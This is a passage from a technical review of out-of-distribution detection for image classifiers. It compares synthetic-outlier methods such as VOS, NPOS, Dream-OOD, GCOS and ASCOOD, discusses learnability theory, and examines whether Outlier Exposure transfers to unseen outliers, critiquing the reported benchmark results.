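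With compact classes, the two methods differ only in how they sample outliers, so the 9.3-point gain is good evidence for nearest-neighbour sampling in that setting. With the ordinary loss, the gain nearly disappears, although the two entries in that row also use different detection scores. A post-hoc nearest-neighbour score on an ordinarily fine-tuned CLIP also reached 17.9%, without any synthetic outliers.

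NPOS's advantage also shrank with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. FPR95 fell from 41.3% with VOS sampling to 37.9% with NPOS, but AUROC was 91.2% for both. NPOS did better on textures and on plants and animals, and worse on both sets of scenes. Its sampling adds little training time, since training on the 100 classes took 30.8 minutes with NPOS and 30.0 with VOS.

### Turning outlying features into pictures

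A point generated in feature space has no corresponding image, so nobody can look at it to check whether it represents an outlier. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) instead generates outlier images with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that creates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in many small steps. The prompt has to say what the image should show, so it can't simply ask for an outlier.

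Dream-OOD first trains an image encoder so that each picture's embedding points in the same direction as the text embedding of its class name. The embeddings of hen pictures, for example, cluster around the embedding of the word "hen". The method then applies NPOS sampling to the picture embeddings, rescales each sampled point to the length of the original text embedding, and puts it in the prompt in place of the class name. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the altered prompt. The classifier trains on these pictures with a logistic loss on the energy, much as in VOS. Because the outliers are now images, they train every layer of the network.

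Adding more noise in the sampling step makes the pictures look stranger. As the variance rises, the samples made from "jellyfish" and "ladybug" gradually lose their resemblance to either animal. At a variance of 0.2, the outliers were too distant to help the classifier much.

Du and colleagues generated 1,000 images per class and trained ResNet-34 classifiers. The table compares the average FPR95 and AUROC with those of earlier methods, including ReAct, a post-hoc method that limits unusually large activations.

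| Method | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, energy | 48.7% / 89.5% | 80.2% / 77.1% |
| Ordinary network, ReAct | 41.2% / 91.6% | 77.5% / 78.9% |
| Boundary GAN | 85.4% / 67.0% | 87.4% / 69.2% |
| VOS | 49.0% / 90.0% | 74.0% / 79.5% |
| NPOS | 44.0% / 89.0% | 46.7% / 85.9% |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8% / 92.0% | 40.3% / 90.2% |

On ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD beat ReAct by only 0.4 points of AUROC, although ReAct requires no retraining or generated images. NPOS had accepted 5.8% of outliers with CLIP but accepted 44.0% with a ResNet-34, so most of its earlier success probably came from CLIP's features.

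Dream-OOD's lead over NPOS on CIFAR-100 depends heavily on iSUN, a set of scenes on which its FPR95 was only 1.1%. On the other four test sets, its average FPR95 was 50.1%, compared with 45.4% for NPOS, although its AUROC was still higher. Dream-OOD may do well on iSUN because both its generated pictures and the iSUN scenes had to be shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which can leave similar artefacts.

Every training outlier in Dream-OOD is synthetic and every familiar input is a real photograph, so the classifier could lower its loss by recognising the style of Stable Diffusion and ignoring the subject. Du and colleagues also used the method to generate familiar pictures, which improved classification accuracy. Adding those pictures to the familiar examples in the detection loss would remove the shortcut.

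Dream-OOD uses Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 5 billion captioned pictures. These surely include many of the animals, scenes and textures in the test sets. So although the method is presented as needing only the familiar data and its class names, it replaces a collected set of outliers with a generator trained on a much larger collection. It also has to run the diffusion model 100,000 times before the classifier's training can start.

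### Newer ways to choose the points

*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) argues that adding noise to boundary examples produces outliers that are too similar to one another. Its method, HamOS, moves each point through feature space in a series of long steps and uses the places where it stops as outliers.

The features lie on a sphere, and each journey starts halfway between the centres of two neighbouring classes, u and v. At any point z, the method averages the distances to the k-th nearest neighbour in each class:

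$$P(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert z - z_{u(k)}\rVert + \lVert z - z_{v(k)}\rVert\big)$$

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats −log P as the height of a landscape, gives the point a random push, and follows its path as if it were a rolling ball. The point therefore tends to move away from both classes, u and v. A separate rule rejects any stopping point where the estimated density of familiar data is much higher than at the start. This rule matters because P increases only in proportion to distance from u and v and ignores all other classes.

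The classifier then learns to give these points uniform predictions. (The loss as printed has the opposite sign from the Outlier Exposure (OE) penalty, so minimising it would reward confident predictions; the code may differ.) Li and Zhang add this term to the CIDER loss, so CIDER alone is the natural control. HamOS lowered average FPR95 from CIDER's 16.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10, from 49.6% to 46.7% on CIFAR-100, and from 46.3% to 44.6% on ImageNet-1K. Changing the score had a much larger effect on ImageNet-1K, where applying the post-hoc score Scale to the HamOS network lowered its FPR95 to 25.6%.

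*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS; Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) chooses a direction first and then a distance. It sets aside the directions that account for roughly the first 90% of the variance in a class's features, leaving those in which the features vary least. It then moves from the class mean μ along one of the remaining directions w, or along their average, to a point μ + αw.

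GCOS chooses α by first computing the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations, for a set of familiar calibration examples. It then places the outlier at a distance between the 95th and 99th percentiles of these distances. Along a single direction with variance s², the squared distance is α²/s². If the squared distances at these percentiles were 9 and 16 and s were 0.1, α would lie between 0.3 and 0.4.

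The percentiles come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that can guarantee error rates. Karzanov and Detyniecki acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold during training, because the network keeps changing in response to its own calibration data. By construction, 4% of the calibration examples are as far from the mean as the outliers are. The outliers are unusual because their whole distance lies in one direction. For an ideal Gaussian with 128 features, the 95th percentile of distance is about 12.5 standard deviations, which a familiar input would almost never reach along a single feature.

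The study compared GCOS with VOS, Dream-OOD and NCIS, a 2024 successor to Dream-OOD that uses a normalising flow (an invertible network) to follow curved distributions of embeddings. The AUROCs were:

| Familiar data | Outliers | No outlier training | VOS | Dream-OOD | NCIS | GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | same digits, other colours | 85.6% | 94.7% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 99.5% |
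| Dog breeds | similar breeds | 88.4% | 99.3% | 79.0% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Intact products | defective products | 94.9% | 80.4% | 94.7% | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| Diabetic eye disease | other eye diseases | 69.7% | 70.5% | 73.4% | 75.3% | 79.2% |

GCOS has the best average, but only the dog and eye-disease tests include unknown classes. The red 7s and scratched bottles in the other tests still belong to known classes. On the dog test, GCOS led VOS by 0.3 points. The FPR95 figures for that test are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that it used very few unfamiliar dogs.

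On defective products, VOS did much worse than training without outliers. This may be partly because the study scored inputs by their raw energy instead of the output of φ. The one-dimensional example showed that φ may have to flag very low energies as well as high ones, but the raw energy would rank outliers with very low energies as the most familiar inputs.

### Perturbing the pixels that carry the class

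Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, makes outlier pictures without a generator. The method, ASCOOD, tries to destroy the object in a training picture while keeping the background. It computes the gradient G of the correct class's logit with respect to each pixel and adds a large multiple of it to the picture:

$$x' = x + \alpha G, \qquad G = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x}$$

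A picture with two pixels, a and b, might have a logit of 5a + 0.1b. If both pixels are 0.5, the logit is 2.55. Adding 0.1 times the gradient changes a to 1.0 and b only to 0.51, which raises the logit to 5.05. The network becomes more confident even though the pixel that carried the class evidence has changed a lot. Training then pushes the prediction for the changed picture, x′, towards uniform.

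ASCOOD's outliers keep the original image's background, which helps when a classifier relies too much on background. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so an ordinary network tends to classify a water scene as a waterbird. ASCOOD trains the network on water scenes with a corrupted bird as outliers, so it learns that water isn't enough to identify a waterbird. On outliers with familiar backgrounds, ASCOOD had an FPR95 of 11.4%, compared with 59.2% for the energy score of an ordinary network.

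ASCOOD also standardises each input's features to a fixed mean and spread, which fixes their length and limits overconfidence. The paper defines its penalty for outliers as KL(p‖U), the reverse of the OE order, but gives the gradient of KL(U‖p). The difference matters for confident mistakes, such as the teapot that a network classified as a cat with 93.6% probability, where the gradient on the cat logit is 0.20 with KL(p‖U) and 0.60 with KL(U‖p).

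Regmi also tried subtracting the gradient and shuffling the most important pixels. For a classifier of car models, with unseen car models as outliers, adding the gradient gave an AUROC of 91.9%, subtracting it gave 86.3% and shuffling gave 85.4%, compared with 87.1% for an ordinary network with MSP. Shuffling destroys the car just as thoroughly as adding the gradient, so destroying the object is not enough to make a useful outlier. For CIFAR-100, however, the paper's main result appears to come from shuffled pixels, so the best perturbation depends on the data.

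### Low density and unknown classes

VOS, NPOS and Dream-OOD all assume that a point where familiar features are sparse represents an input outside the known classes. There is little mathematical reason to expect this. Tao and colleagues define the outlier distribution as the familiar distribution restricted to its least dense region, which contains 5% of familiar inputs. Perfect samples from it would be rare members of the known classes, such as hairless cats. VOS has the same problem because it samples from a Gaussian fitted to a known class, so if the fit to cats were exact, every sample would represent a possible cat.

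In practice the fits are inexact and NPOS adds noise, so many points fall outside the data, but others don't. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS while a classifier learns new classes over time, notes that some of the sampled points lie among the training examples. Li and Zhang report that VOS can also place outliers inside in-distribution clusters. Some points may not correspond to any image. For example, if the last hidden layer ends in ReLU units, a Gaussian sample can have negative features, which no input can produce.

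The assumption also fails when an unfamiliar input falls where familiar data are dense. The features of a fox image might fall among those of dogs, for example, but none of these methods will sample an outlier there.

Dream-OOD allows a more direct test, because a diffusion model can also generate pictures from the names of other classes, and these should show real things outside the known classes. Du and colleagues used the names of the 900 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-100 to generate as many pictures as they had from sampled embeddings. Training on the pictures from class names gave an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 92.0% for Dream-OOD and 89.5% for the energy score of an ordinary network. These pictures fit the definition of an outlier better than Dream-OOD's, but training on them gave worse detection than using no outliers. This suggests that synthetic outliers help mainly by tightening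 the region where the classifier is confident, whether or not they depict unknown classes.

### Noise and real outliers as controls

If the position of the synthetic points matters, they should beat random noise. Du and colleagues tested this with a detector of 20 everyday objects, using COCO pictures as test outliers:

| Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, energy score | 83.7% |
| Familiar features with added noise | 68.0% |
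| GAN pictures | 83.7% |
| Pure Gaussian noise in feature space | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Real pictures, with the OE loss | 90.2% |

Using pure noise as outliers gave almost half of VOS's improvement over the ordinary detector. Adding noise to familiar features made detection much worse, presumably because many of the resulting points were still familiar. Real outliers worked best, although the loss was also different in that comparison.

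The noise control for Dream-OOD adds random noise to the text embedding of the class name before generating the picture. On CIFAR-100, this control gave an AUROC of 88.8%, compared with 90.2% for the full method and 77.1% for the energy score of an ordinary network, so careful sampling accounts for about a tenth of the gain. On ImageNet-100, the control gave 89.9%, barely above the ordinary network's 89.5%, so most of Dream-OOD's smaller gain there seems to come from its sampling.

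Regmi ran real and synthetic outliers under one protocol. The AUROCs below use unseen models as outliers for aircraft and cars, and familiar backgrounds with unfamiliar subjects for birds:

| Familiar data | Energy, no outliers | OE, real outliers | VOS | NPOS | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 92.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 84.1% | 91.4% |
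| Waterbirds | 77.7% | 92.6% | 78.7% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| Aircraft | 85.8% | 82.9% | 85.4% | 72.0% | 89.8% |
| Cars | 86.8% | 85.6% | 86.4% | 56.0% | 91.9% |

ASCOOD beat real outliers on all five, but the real outliers were not always well chosen. For the bird classifier, they were photographs of cars, which contain neither birds nor the misleading backgrounds. Part of ASCOOD's lead comes from standardising the features. Without that step, its FPR95 on cars rose from 40.8% to 54.9%, compared with 60.3% for OE. Its AUROC was still 90.2%, so the synthetic outliers probably contribute. The bird, aircraft and car classifiers also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so their training still used outside pictures.

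VOS hardly differs from the ordinary energy score in most rows of this table. In the original study, it cut FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 33.0% to 24.9%. Regmi measured a drop from 38.8% to 38.1%, while Li and Zhang measured a rise from 41.9% to 42.4%, with a standard deviation of 21 points between runs of VOS. Both retests used different test sets and training settings from the original study, but a method meant for unknown outliers should not depend so strongly on either.

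## Whether training on some outliers helps detect others

An operator rarely knows which outliers a classifier will meet, so training on outliers is most useful if it also helps detect kinds that nobody collected. This requires a detector trained on one outlier distribution to work on another that wasn't used for training or tuning. Many experiments test a weaker claim. If a researcher chooses λ using images from the test outliers, or takes the training and test outliers from the same web collection, a good result doesn't show that the detector will recognise unfamiliar kinds of outlier.

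### Learning from familiar data alone

Some theoretical work on detectors trained without outliers shows what training outliers would have to add. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this case using PAC (probably approximately correct) learning theory. The paper considers a collection of possible situations, each with a familiar distribution and an outlier distribution. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the familiar data grow, at a rate that holds for every situation in the collection.

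The error depends on α, the share of outliers among the test inputs:

$$R^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\mathrm{in}} + \alpha\,R_{\mathrm{out}}$$

Here $R_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the average loss on familiar inputs and $R_{\mathrm{out}}$ the average loss on outliers. The algorithm can't adapt to α, because nothing in its training data reveals it. For a given training set it produces one detector, whose error is a straight line in α. Fang and colleagues show that learning therefore requires a "linear condition":

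$$\min_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\min_h R_{\mathrm{in}}(h) + \alpha \min_h R_{\mathrm{out}}(h)$$

In words, the detector h that is best for the mixture must also be as good on familiar inputs, and as good on outliers, as any detector designed for one of them alone. (Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, a value that detectors may only approach.)

The linear condition fails if familiar inputs and outliers overlap. Suppose a tenth of the familiar pictures and a fifth of the outliers are indistinguishable plush toys, and everything else is easy to classify. Accepting the toys gives an error of 0.2α, and rejecting them gives 0.1(1 − α), so accepting is better only if α, the share of outliers among the test inputs, is below a third. Neither choice gives zero error for every α, as the condition requires. Detection is therefore impossible to learn, in this strict sense, over any collection of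 situations that includes such an overlap and allows every value of α.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a longer version of the theory and proves that the problem remains with AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on α. Its condition for AUROC is that the best result on a mixture of two outlier distributions equals the weighted average of the best results on each.

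Training on one kind of outlier can make another kind harder to detect, even with unlimited data and a perfect network. In an invented example, half of a classifier's familiar pictures show dogs and half show trucks. One set of outliers contains foxes that look exactly like the dogs, and another contains buses that look exactly like the trucks. The best detector for foxes scores trucks as more familiar than dogs, which gives an AUROC of 75%. The best detector for buses scores dogs as more familiar than trucks and also reaches 75%. Neither ranking does better than 50% against an equal mixture of foxes and buses. A detector that learned its ranking from foxes alone would have an AUROC of 25% on buses, well below the 50% expected by chance.

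Removing the overlap doesn't make detection learnable in general. A detector trained only on scattered familiar examples must still classify inputs that fall between them, which could be familiar or outliers. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can handle every pair of non-overlapping distributions if its detectors have a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points they can label in every possible way), can reject any given point, and can accept infinitely many inputs. Neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, detection is learnable over all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

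Digital images satisfy that last condition, since there are finitely many colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels (about 10^7398). Meeting it does not help in practice, because the 2024 version shows that ranking by AUROC is also unlearnable if the number of possible inputs is finite but large compared with the VC dimension of the comparisons the detector can make. By its formula, a VC dimension of one million is too small once there are about 460 million possible inputs.

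These theorems cover the worst case, in which a single algorithm must succeed on every conceivable pair of distributions, including pairs that no camera would produce. For the more realistic case of finitely many familiar distributions and a bounded set of inputs, Fang and colleagues find a necessary and sufficient condition for detection to be learnable. For each familiar distribution, one detector must be nearly the best possible for familiar inputs and for every outlier distribution that might accompany them. The condition fails for the dogs and trucks if both foxes and buses can occur. Fang and colleagues conclude that no detector will work everywhere, but that detection is learnable for images when the outliers clearly differ from the familiar data in both label and style, as far outliers do.

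### What a gap between the distributions adds

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more hopeful conclusions by relaxing the definition of learnability. They let the number of training examples depend on the unknown familiar distribution, whereas Fang and colleagues require one rate that covers all familiar distributions. Even under the relaxed definition, a lack of overlap between outliers and familiar inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. But detection is learnable if every outlier is more than some known distance τ from all familiar inputs.

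The detector behind this result accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example and rejects it otherwise. It can't accept an outlier, because no outlier lies that close to a training example. With few training examples it also rejects many familiar inputs, but it rejects fewer as the examples fill in the familiar region.

If that region also has a known maximum width, a fixed number of examples is enough for any desired accuracy, but that number can be enormous. With τ = 1, the detector is safe on a line ten units long once it has an example in each of the ten segments of length 1. Dividing a ten-dimensional cube with sides ten units long in the same way gives ten billion cells, and even one example in each may not be enough, because the cells' diagonals are longer than τ.

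Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for non-overlapping distributions in which either the familiar or the outlier density varies smoothly. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have properties like these. A fixed gap is plausible between photographs of dogs and pictures of house numbers, but hard to defend between dogs and foxes. The gap could also exist in a network's features rather than in pixels, but only if the network has kept whatever distinguishes the two animals.

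Including outliers in the training set can replace some of these assumptions with evidence. If the set includes foxes, the detector can learn which side of the boundary they are on. The theorems above don't cover this case, because their algorithms are trained only on familiar data.

### A bound based on distance

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, analyse Outlier Exposure (OE) directly. They ask how large the loss on test outliers can be after training on outliers from a different source. Write $R_{\mathrm{train}}$ and $R_{\mathrm{test}}$ for the average penalty on training and test outliers, and $\hat\theta$ for the trained weights. With high probability,

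$$R_{\mathrm{in}}(\hat\theta)+\lambda R_{\mathrm{test}}(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \min_\theta\big[R_{\mathrm{in}}(\theta)+\lambda R_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta)\big] + \lambda L\,W + O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)+O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\Big)$$

where n and m are the numbers of familiar examples and training outliers. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two outlier distributions, which is the smallest average distance that examples of one would have to move to reproduce the other. If the training outliers sit at 1 and 3 on a line and the test outliers at 4 and 6, each must move by 3, so W = 3. L is the Lipschitz constant of the outlier penalty, the most that the penalty can change per unit of distance.

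The middle term comes from pairing each test outlier with a training outlier. Their penalties can differ by at most L times the distance between them, so the average penalties differ by at most LW. With L = 0.2 in the example, the average penalty can be at most 0.6 higher on test outliers than on training outliers. Collecting more training outliers from the same source reduces the last term of the bound but leaves W unchanged.

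The bound assumes that both losses have an upper limit. The uniform penalty grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero, so it has an upper limit only if the probabilities stay above some minimum. The bound also assumes that L is finite, and it is informative only if L is small. In a three-class classifier, a prediction of 93.6% for cat has a penalty only 1.30 above the lowest possible value. If LW exceeds 1.30, the bound allows predictions this confident on every test outlier.

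The bound shows that a larger distance weakens the guarantee, not that it makes detection worse, as Wang and colleagues conclude. The loss can be low even when its upper bound is high, and W doesn't depend on where the familiar data are. A test outlier could be far from the training outliers and even farther from anything familiar. Hendrycks and colleagues observed such a case in the OE study. They trained a house-number classifier using photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images as training outliers, then tested it on icons and emojis. At the threshold that catches 95% of the icons, the share of house numbers wrongly flagged fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

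### Training on the worst nearby outliers

Wang and colleagues use the bound to design a method called Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), which trains on the hardest outlier distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the collected outliers. This shrinks the distance term in the bound from LW to L(W − ρ), and removes it if ρ is at least W. But the first term grows, because the network has to handle the worst case within that radius.

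Ignoring sampling error, the exchange can't weaken the guarantee as long as ρ is no larger than W, because the worst case within the radius raises the penalty by at most Lρ. But the range of useful radii is narrow when the test outliers are close to the familiar data. Suppose the training outliers are at distance 10 from the familiar data and the test outliers are at distance 1. The test outliers must then be at least 9 from the training outliers, so removing the distance term requires a radius of 9 or more. At a radius of 10, the allowed distributions include the familiar data itself, and DAL would train the network to give uniform predictions for familiar inputs such as cats.

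The algorithm works on features instead of images. For each training outlier, it takes ten gradient steps that change the features to increase the uniform penalty minus a term that grows with the size of the change. It then trains the network on the altered features and adjusts that term to keep the average change near ρ. This is practical, but it weakens the connection to the theory, because the network can rescale its features during training, and a feature change of a given size then corresponds to a different change in the image.

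The experiments used a WideResNet with 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers, and Wang and colleagues tuned the settings without the test outliers. The table gives FPR95 as the share of outliers accepted, averaged over five test sets except in the last row:

| Familiar data | Test outliers | Ordinary network, MSP | OE | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | average of five sets | 50.2% | 4.7% | 2.7% |
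| CIFAR-100 | average of five sets | 78.6% | 43.1% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | not given | 29.4% | 25.5% |

OE's benefit clearly transfers to these test sets, which contain textures, house numbers and three kinds of scene. Its advantage is smaller over KNN+, a stronger method that uses no outliers in training. KNN+ trains a network with a contrastive loss and scores inputs by their nearest neighbours in the network's features. It accepted 13.0% of the test outliers for CIFAR-10 and 45.2% for CIFAR-100, where it differed from OE by two points.

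DAL improves greatly on OE for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, but almost three quarters of the improvement comes from two outlier test sets, house numbers and one set of scenes. On another set of scenes, Places365, FPR95 fell only from 54.3% to 49.4%. When CIFAR-100 pictures were used as near outliers for CIFAR-10, DAL lowered FPR95 by four points but raised AUROC only from 94.2% to 94.3%.

It is hard to tell how much of DAL's advantage over OE comes from searching for worst cases. Wang and colleagues trained DAL for 50 epochs but ran the other methods with their authors' suggested settings, which for OE meant 10 epochs of fine-tuning at a much lower learning rate. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that longer training with outliers by itself improves OE. Training plain OE on DAL's schedule would show how much the schedule contributes.

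### One pair of datasets in both directions

The early experiments of Lee and colleagues, in which house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10 images took turns as the familiar data and the training outliers, contain both a striking success and a striking failure. The table shows the share of outliers rejected when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, for ordinary training and for training with the uniform penalty:

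| Familiar data | Test outliers | Used as training outliers | Ordinary → with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | yes | 47.4% → 99.9% |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | no | 49.0% → 100.0% |
| SVHN | scenes | no | 46.3% → 100.0% |
| SVHN | Gaussian noise | no | 56.1% → 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | yes | 13.7% → 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | no | 13.6% → 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | scenes | no | 14.0% → 10.5% |
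| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | no | 2.8% → 3.3% |

The second classifier recognises house numbers almost perfectly, but it recognises other photographs slightly less well than before. Detecting the training outliers almost perfectly is therefore no evidence that a detector will recognise other kinds of outlier.

Lee and colleagues tuned on images from every outlier dataset, even those they describe as unseen. This makes the success in the table weaker evidence than it looks. It also makes the failure more convincing, because the second classifier did badly despite the tuning.

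Lee and colleagues suggest that house numbers don't cover the range of outliers that a CIFAR-10 classifier encounters. This is plausible, because a network can separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs by learning only what a house number looks like. That is enough to reject everything else when house numbers are the familiar data. But when they are the outliers, it doesn't help the network detect other images that fall outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

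The swap changes both the familiar data and the outliers, so the table alone can't show which matters. The OE study kept CIFAR-10 as the familiar data but used the far more varied Tiny Images collection as the outliers instead of house numbers. At the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 38.7% to 12.1% for scenes and from 42.8% to 12.2% for textures. The network was different, but the comparison suggests that a CIFAR-10 classifier can benefit from outlier training if the outliers are varied enough.

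The OE study also found that training on outliers helped with house numbers, and its test was cleaner because it used one set of training outliers and did no tuning on the test sets. The false positive rate fell from 6.4% to 0.1% even for photographed letters, which are close to digits. The improvement looks smaller than in the table because the ordinary network was already good.

### Variety, size and realism

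Hendrycks and colleagues tested how many kinds of outlier a training set needs. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes and measured the average area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). One input in six in their tests was an outlier, so random guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%.

| Training outliers | AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
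| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Ten CIFAR-100 classes provide about three fifths of the gain from the Tiny Images collection, and classes beyond the first 30 add almost nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues read this as evidence that the variety of outliers matters, not just their number. The experiment doesn't separate the two, because each class has 500 training images, so 30 classes also supply three times as many images as 10. CIFAR-100 was also one of the eight test sets for CIFAR-10, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether they left it out of the averages.

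Other results support their reading better. Cutting the Tiny Images collection to 50,000 pictures barely hurt detection. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 pictures, but from only ten classes, and using it as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved detection over ordinary training. Since the two sets were the same size, the obvious explanation for the difference is variety, although CIFAR-10 is also unusually similar to CIFAR-100.

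The exact source of the training outliers seems to matter less. For a classifier of film reviews, replacing Wikipedia sentences with books from Project Gutenberg changed the average AUROC from 89.3% to 90.1%. For handwritten digits, training on outliers from Tiny Images raised AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0% in preliminary experiments, although the photographs look nothing like digits.

Realism matters more, but only when the training outliers are less realistic than the ones to be detected. Training on noise does little to help a classifier detect photographs. Noisy copies of familiar pictures didn't help in the OE study. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on house numbers and found that Tiny ImageNet pictures and scenes were more useful training outliers than synthetic ones. The discriminator that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained against uniform noise had an average AUROC below chance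 on other outliers.

Training on photographs, by contrast, often helps classifiers detect noise. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Kristiadi and colleagues, training on ImageNet images eliminated the errors on uniform noise and nearly halved those on smooth noise. It did not make CIFAR-10 images any easier to detect, so success on noise does not reliably predict success on near outliers.

Training on outliers does not always help a classifier detect noise. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier in the OE study, the false positive rate on images whose pixels were each set at random to one of two extreme values fell only from 51.7% to 49.0%. On photographs of objects from other classes, it fell from 67.3% to 11.6%. A classifier trained with a large and varied set of outlier photographs can thus still miss inputs that a person would find absurd.

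Averages can also be misleading for text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a character-level language model on newspaper text, with Wikipedia as the outliers. At the threshold that catches 90% of the test outliers, training on the Wikipedia outliers cut the share of familiar passages wrongly flagged from 96.9% to 49.9% when the test outliers were questions and answers from the web. When they were weblogs, the share stayed at 100%, even though the AUROC rose from 69% to 79%. A word-level model trained with outliers from the same collection of articles had error rates of only 3.7% and 0.1%, respectively. The way a model represents its input can therefore determine whether training on some outliers helps it detect others.

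### Harder and larger problems

In the OE study, training on outliers helped the Places365 classifier, which was trained on 1.8 million photographs of scenes, less as the test outliers came closer to the familiar data. The training outliers came from ImageNet-22K, excluding the categories in ImageNet-1K. The false positive rates use the reversed convention, so they give the share of *familiar* scenes wrongly flagged.

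| Test outliers | False positive rate, before → after OE | AUROC, before → after OE |
|---|---|---|
| Icons and emojis | 59.1% → 0.0% | 82.7% → 99.9% |
| House numbers | 19.9% → 0.0% | 96.6% → 100.0% |
| Textures | 84.1% → 49.9% | 66.6% → 91.4% |
| Objects from ImageNet-1K | 86.3% → 65.3% | 63.0% → 86.5% |
| Scenes of unfamiliar kinds | 87.3% → 87.5% | 61.5% → 63.1% |

The results seem to vary with how much the outliers resemble scenes. The distance between training and test outliers can't explain the pattern. House numbers and icons are surely farther from the ImageNet-22K pictures than the ImageNet-1K objects are, yet the classifier learned to detect them perfectly.

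Hendrycks and colleagues trained the Tiny ImageNet and scene classifiers with the same outliers and tested both on ImageNet-1K objects. The false positive rate was 11.6% for the Tiny ImageNet classifier and 65.3% for the scene classifier. The training and test outliers are related in much the same way in both experiments. The main difference is the familiar data, although the networks and image sizes differ too. Pictures of objects usually include some surroundings, and scenes usually include objects, so a scene classifier has a harder boundary to learn. The bound of Wang and colleagues can allow for this difficulty only through its first term, the lowest loss that a network can achieve on the familiar data and the training outliers together.

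OE has helped less in more recent tests on larger images. *AOE* describes a 2026 rerun on 200 ImageNet classes, in which OE barely helped with near outliers and slightly lowered the AUROC on far ones. Lack of variety in the training outliers is an unlikely cause, since they covered 800 classes and the gains for CIFAR-10 levelled off at thirty.

A better explanation may be that the ordinary network had improved. In 2018, the ordinary Tiny ImageNet classifier, which also had 200 ImageNet classes, had an average AUROC of 64.9%, and OE raised it to 92.2%. The 2026 result with OE on far outliers, 88.2%, is fairly close to the 2018 result with OE, while the results without OE differ by 25 points. The test sets and image sizes also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. But much of the early benefit of OE may have come from fixing weaknesses that better ordinary training also fixes.

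Starting from pretrained weights could have the same effect. In Regmi's 2026 comparison, the aircraft and car classifiers started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and OE was slightly worse at detecting unseen aircraft and car models than the energy score of an ordinary network. These unseen models are near outliers, for which OE has been least reliable at every scale, so the results don't show that pretraining removes the benefit for far outliers.

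The claim is also harder to test on large problems, because it is hard to keep the training outliers from overlapping with the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues left outlier-trained methods out of their ImageNet-1K comparison for this reason. The small benchmarks have a milder form of this problem. Both CIFAR datasets come from Tiny Images, which often supplies the training outliers, so test images the network has never seen can still come from the same source as the training outliers. When Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced Tiny Images with OpenImages, their shared discriminator became much worse at detecting CIFAR-100 outliers.

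### Outliers mixed with familiar inputs

If the choice of outliers matters so much, one option is to collect them from the unlabelled inputs a classifier receives after deployment. These inputs arrive constantly and include outliers the classifier needs to detect, but most of them are familiar. Web collections also contain familiar inputs, though in a smaller proportion. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the exact CIFAR images from Tiny Images, but this left other pictures of cats and trucks. Wang and colleagues instead removed pictures whose labels matched a familiar class, so their filtering is only as accurate as the labels.

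The effect of such contamination on OE follows from the earlier formula for the best prediction. Let s be the share of true outliers in the unlabelled data. If training applies the uniform penalty to all of it, the weight on the true class probabilities becomes

$$r = \frac{p_{\mathrm{in}}}{\big[1+\lambda(1-s)\big]\,p_{\mathrm{in}} + \lambda s\,p_{\mathrm{out}}}$$

This still rises with the ratio of familiar to outlier density, so in principle r ranks inputs exactly as it would with clean outliers, but its range changes. With λ = 0.5 and s = 10%, r can't exceed 0.69, even for a picture that never occurs among the outliers. With ten classes, the best prediction for an unmistakable cat is then 72%.

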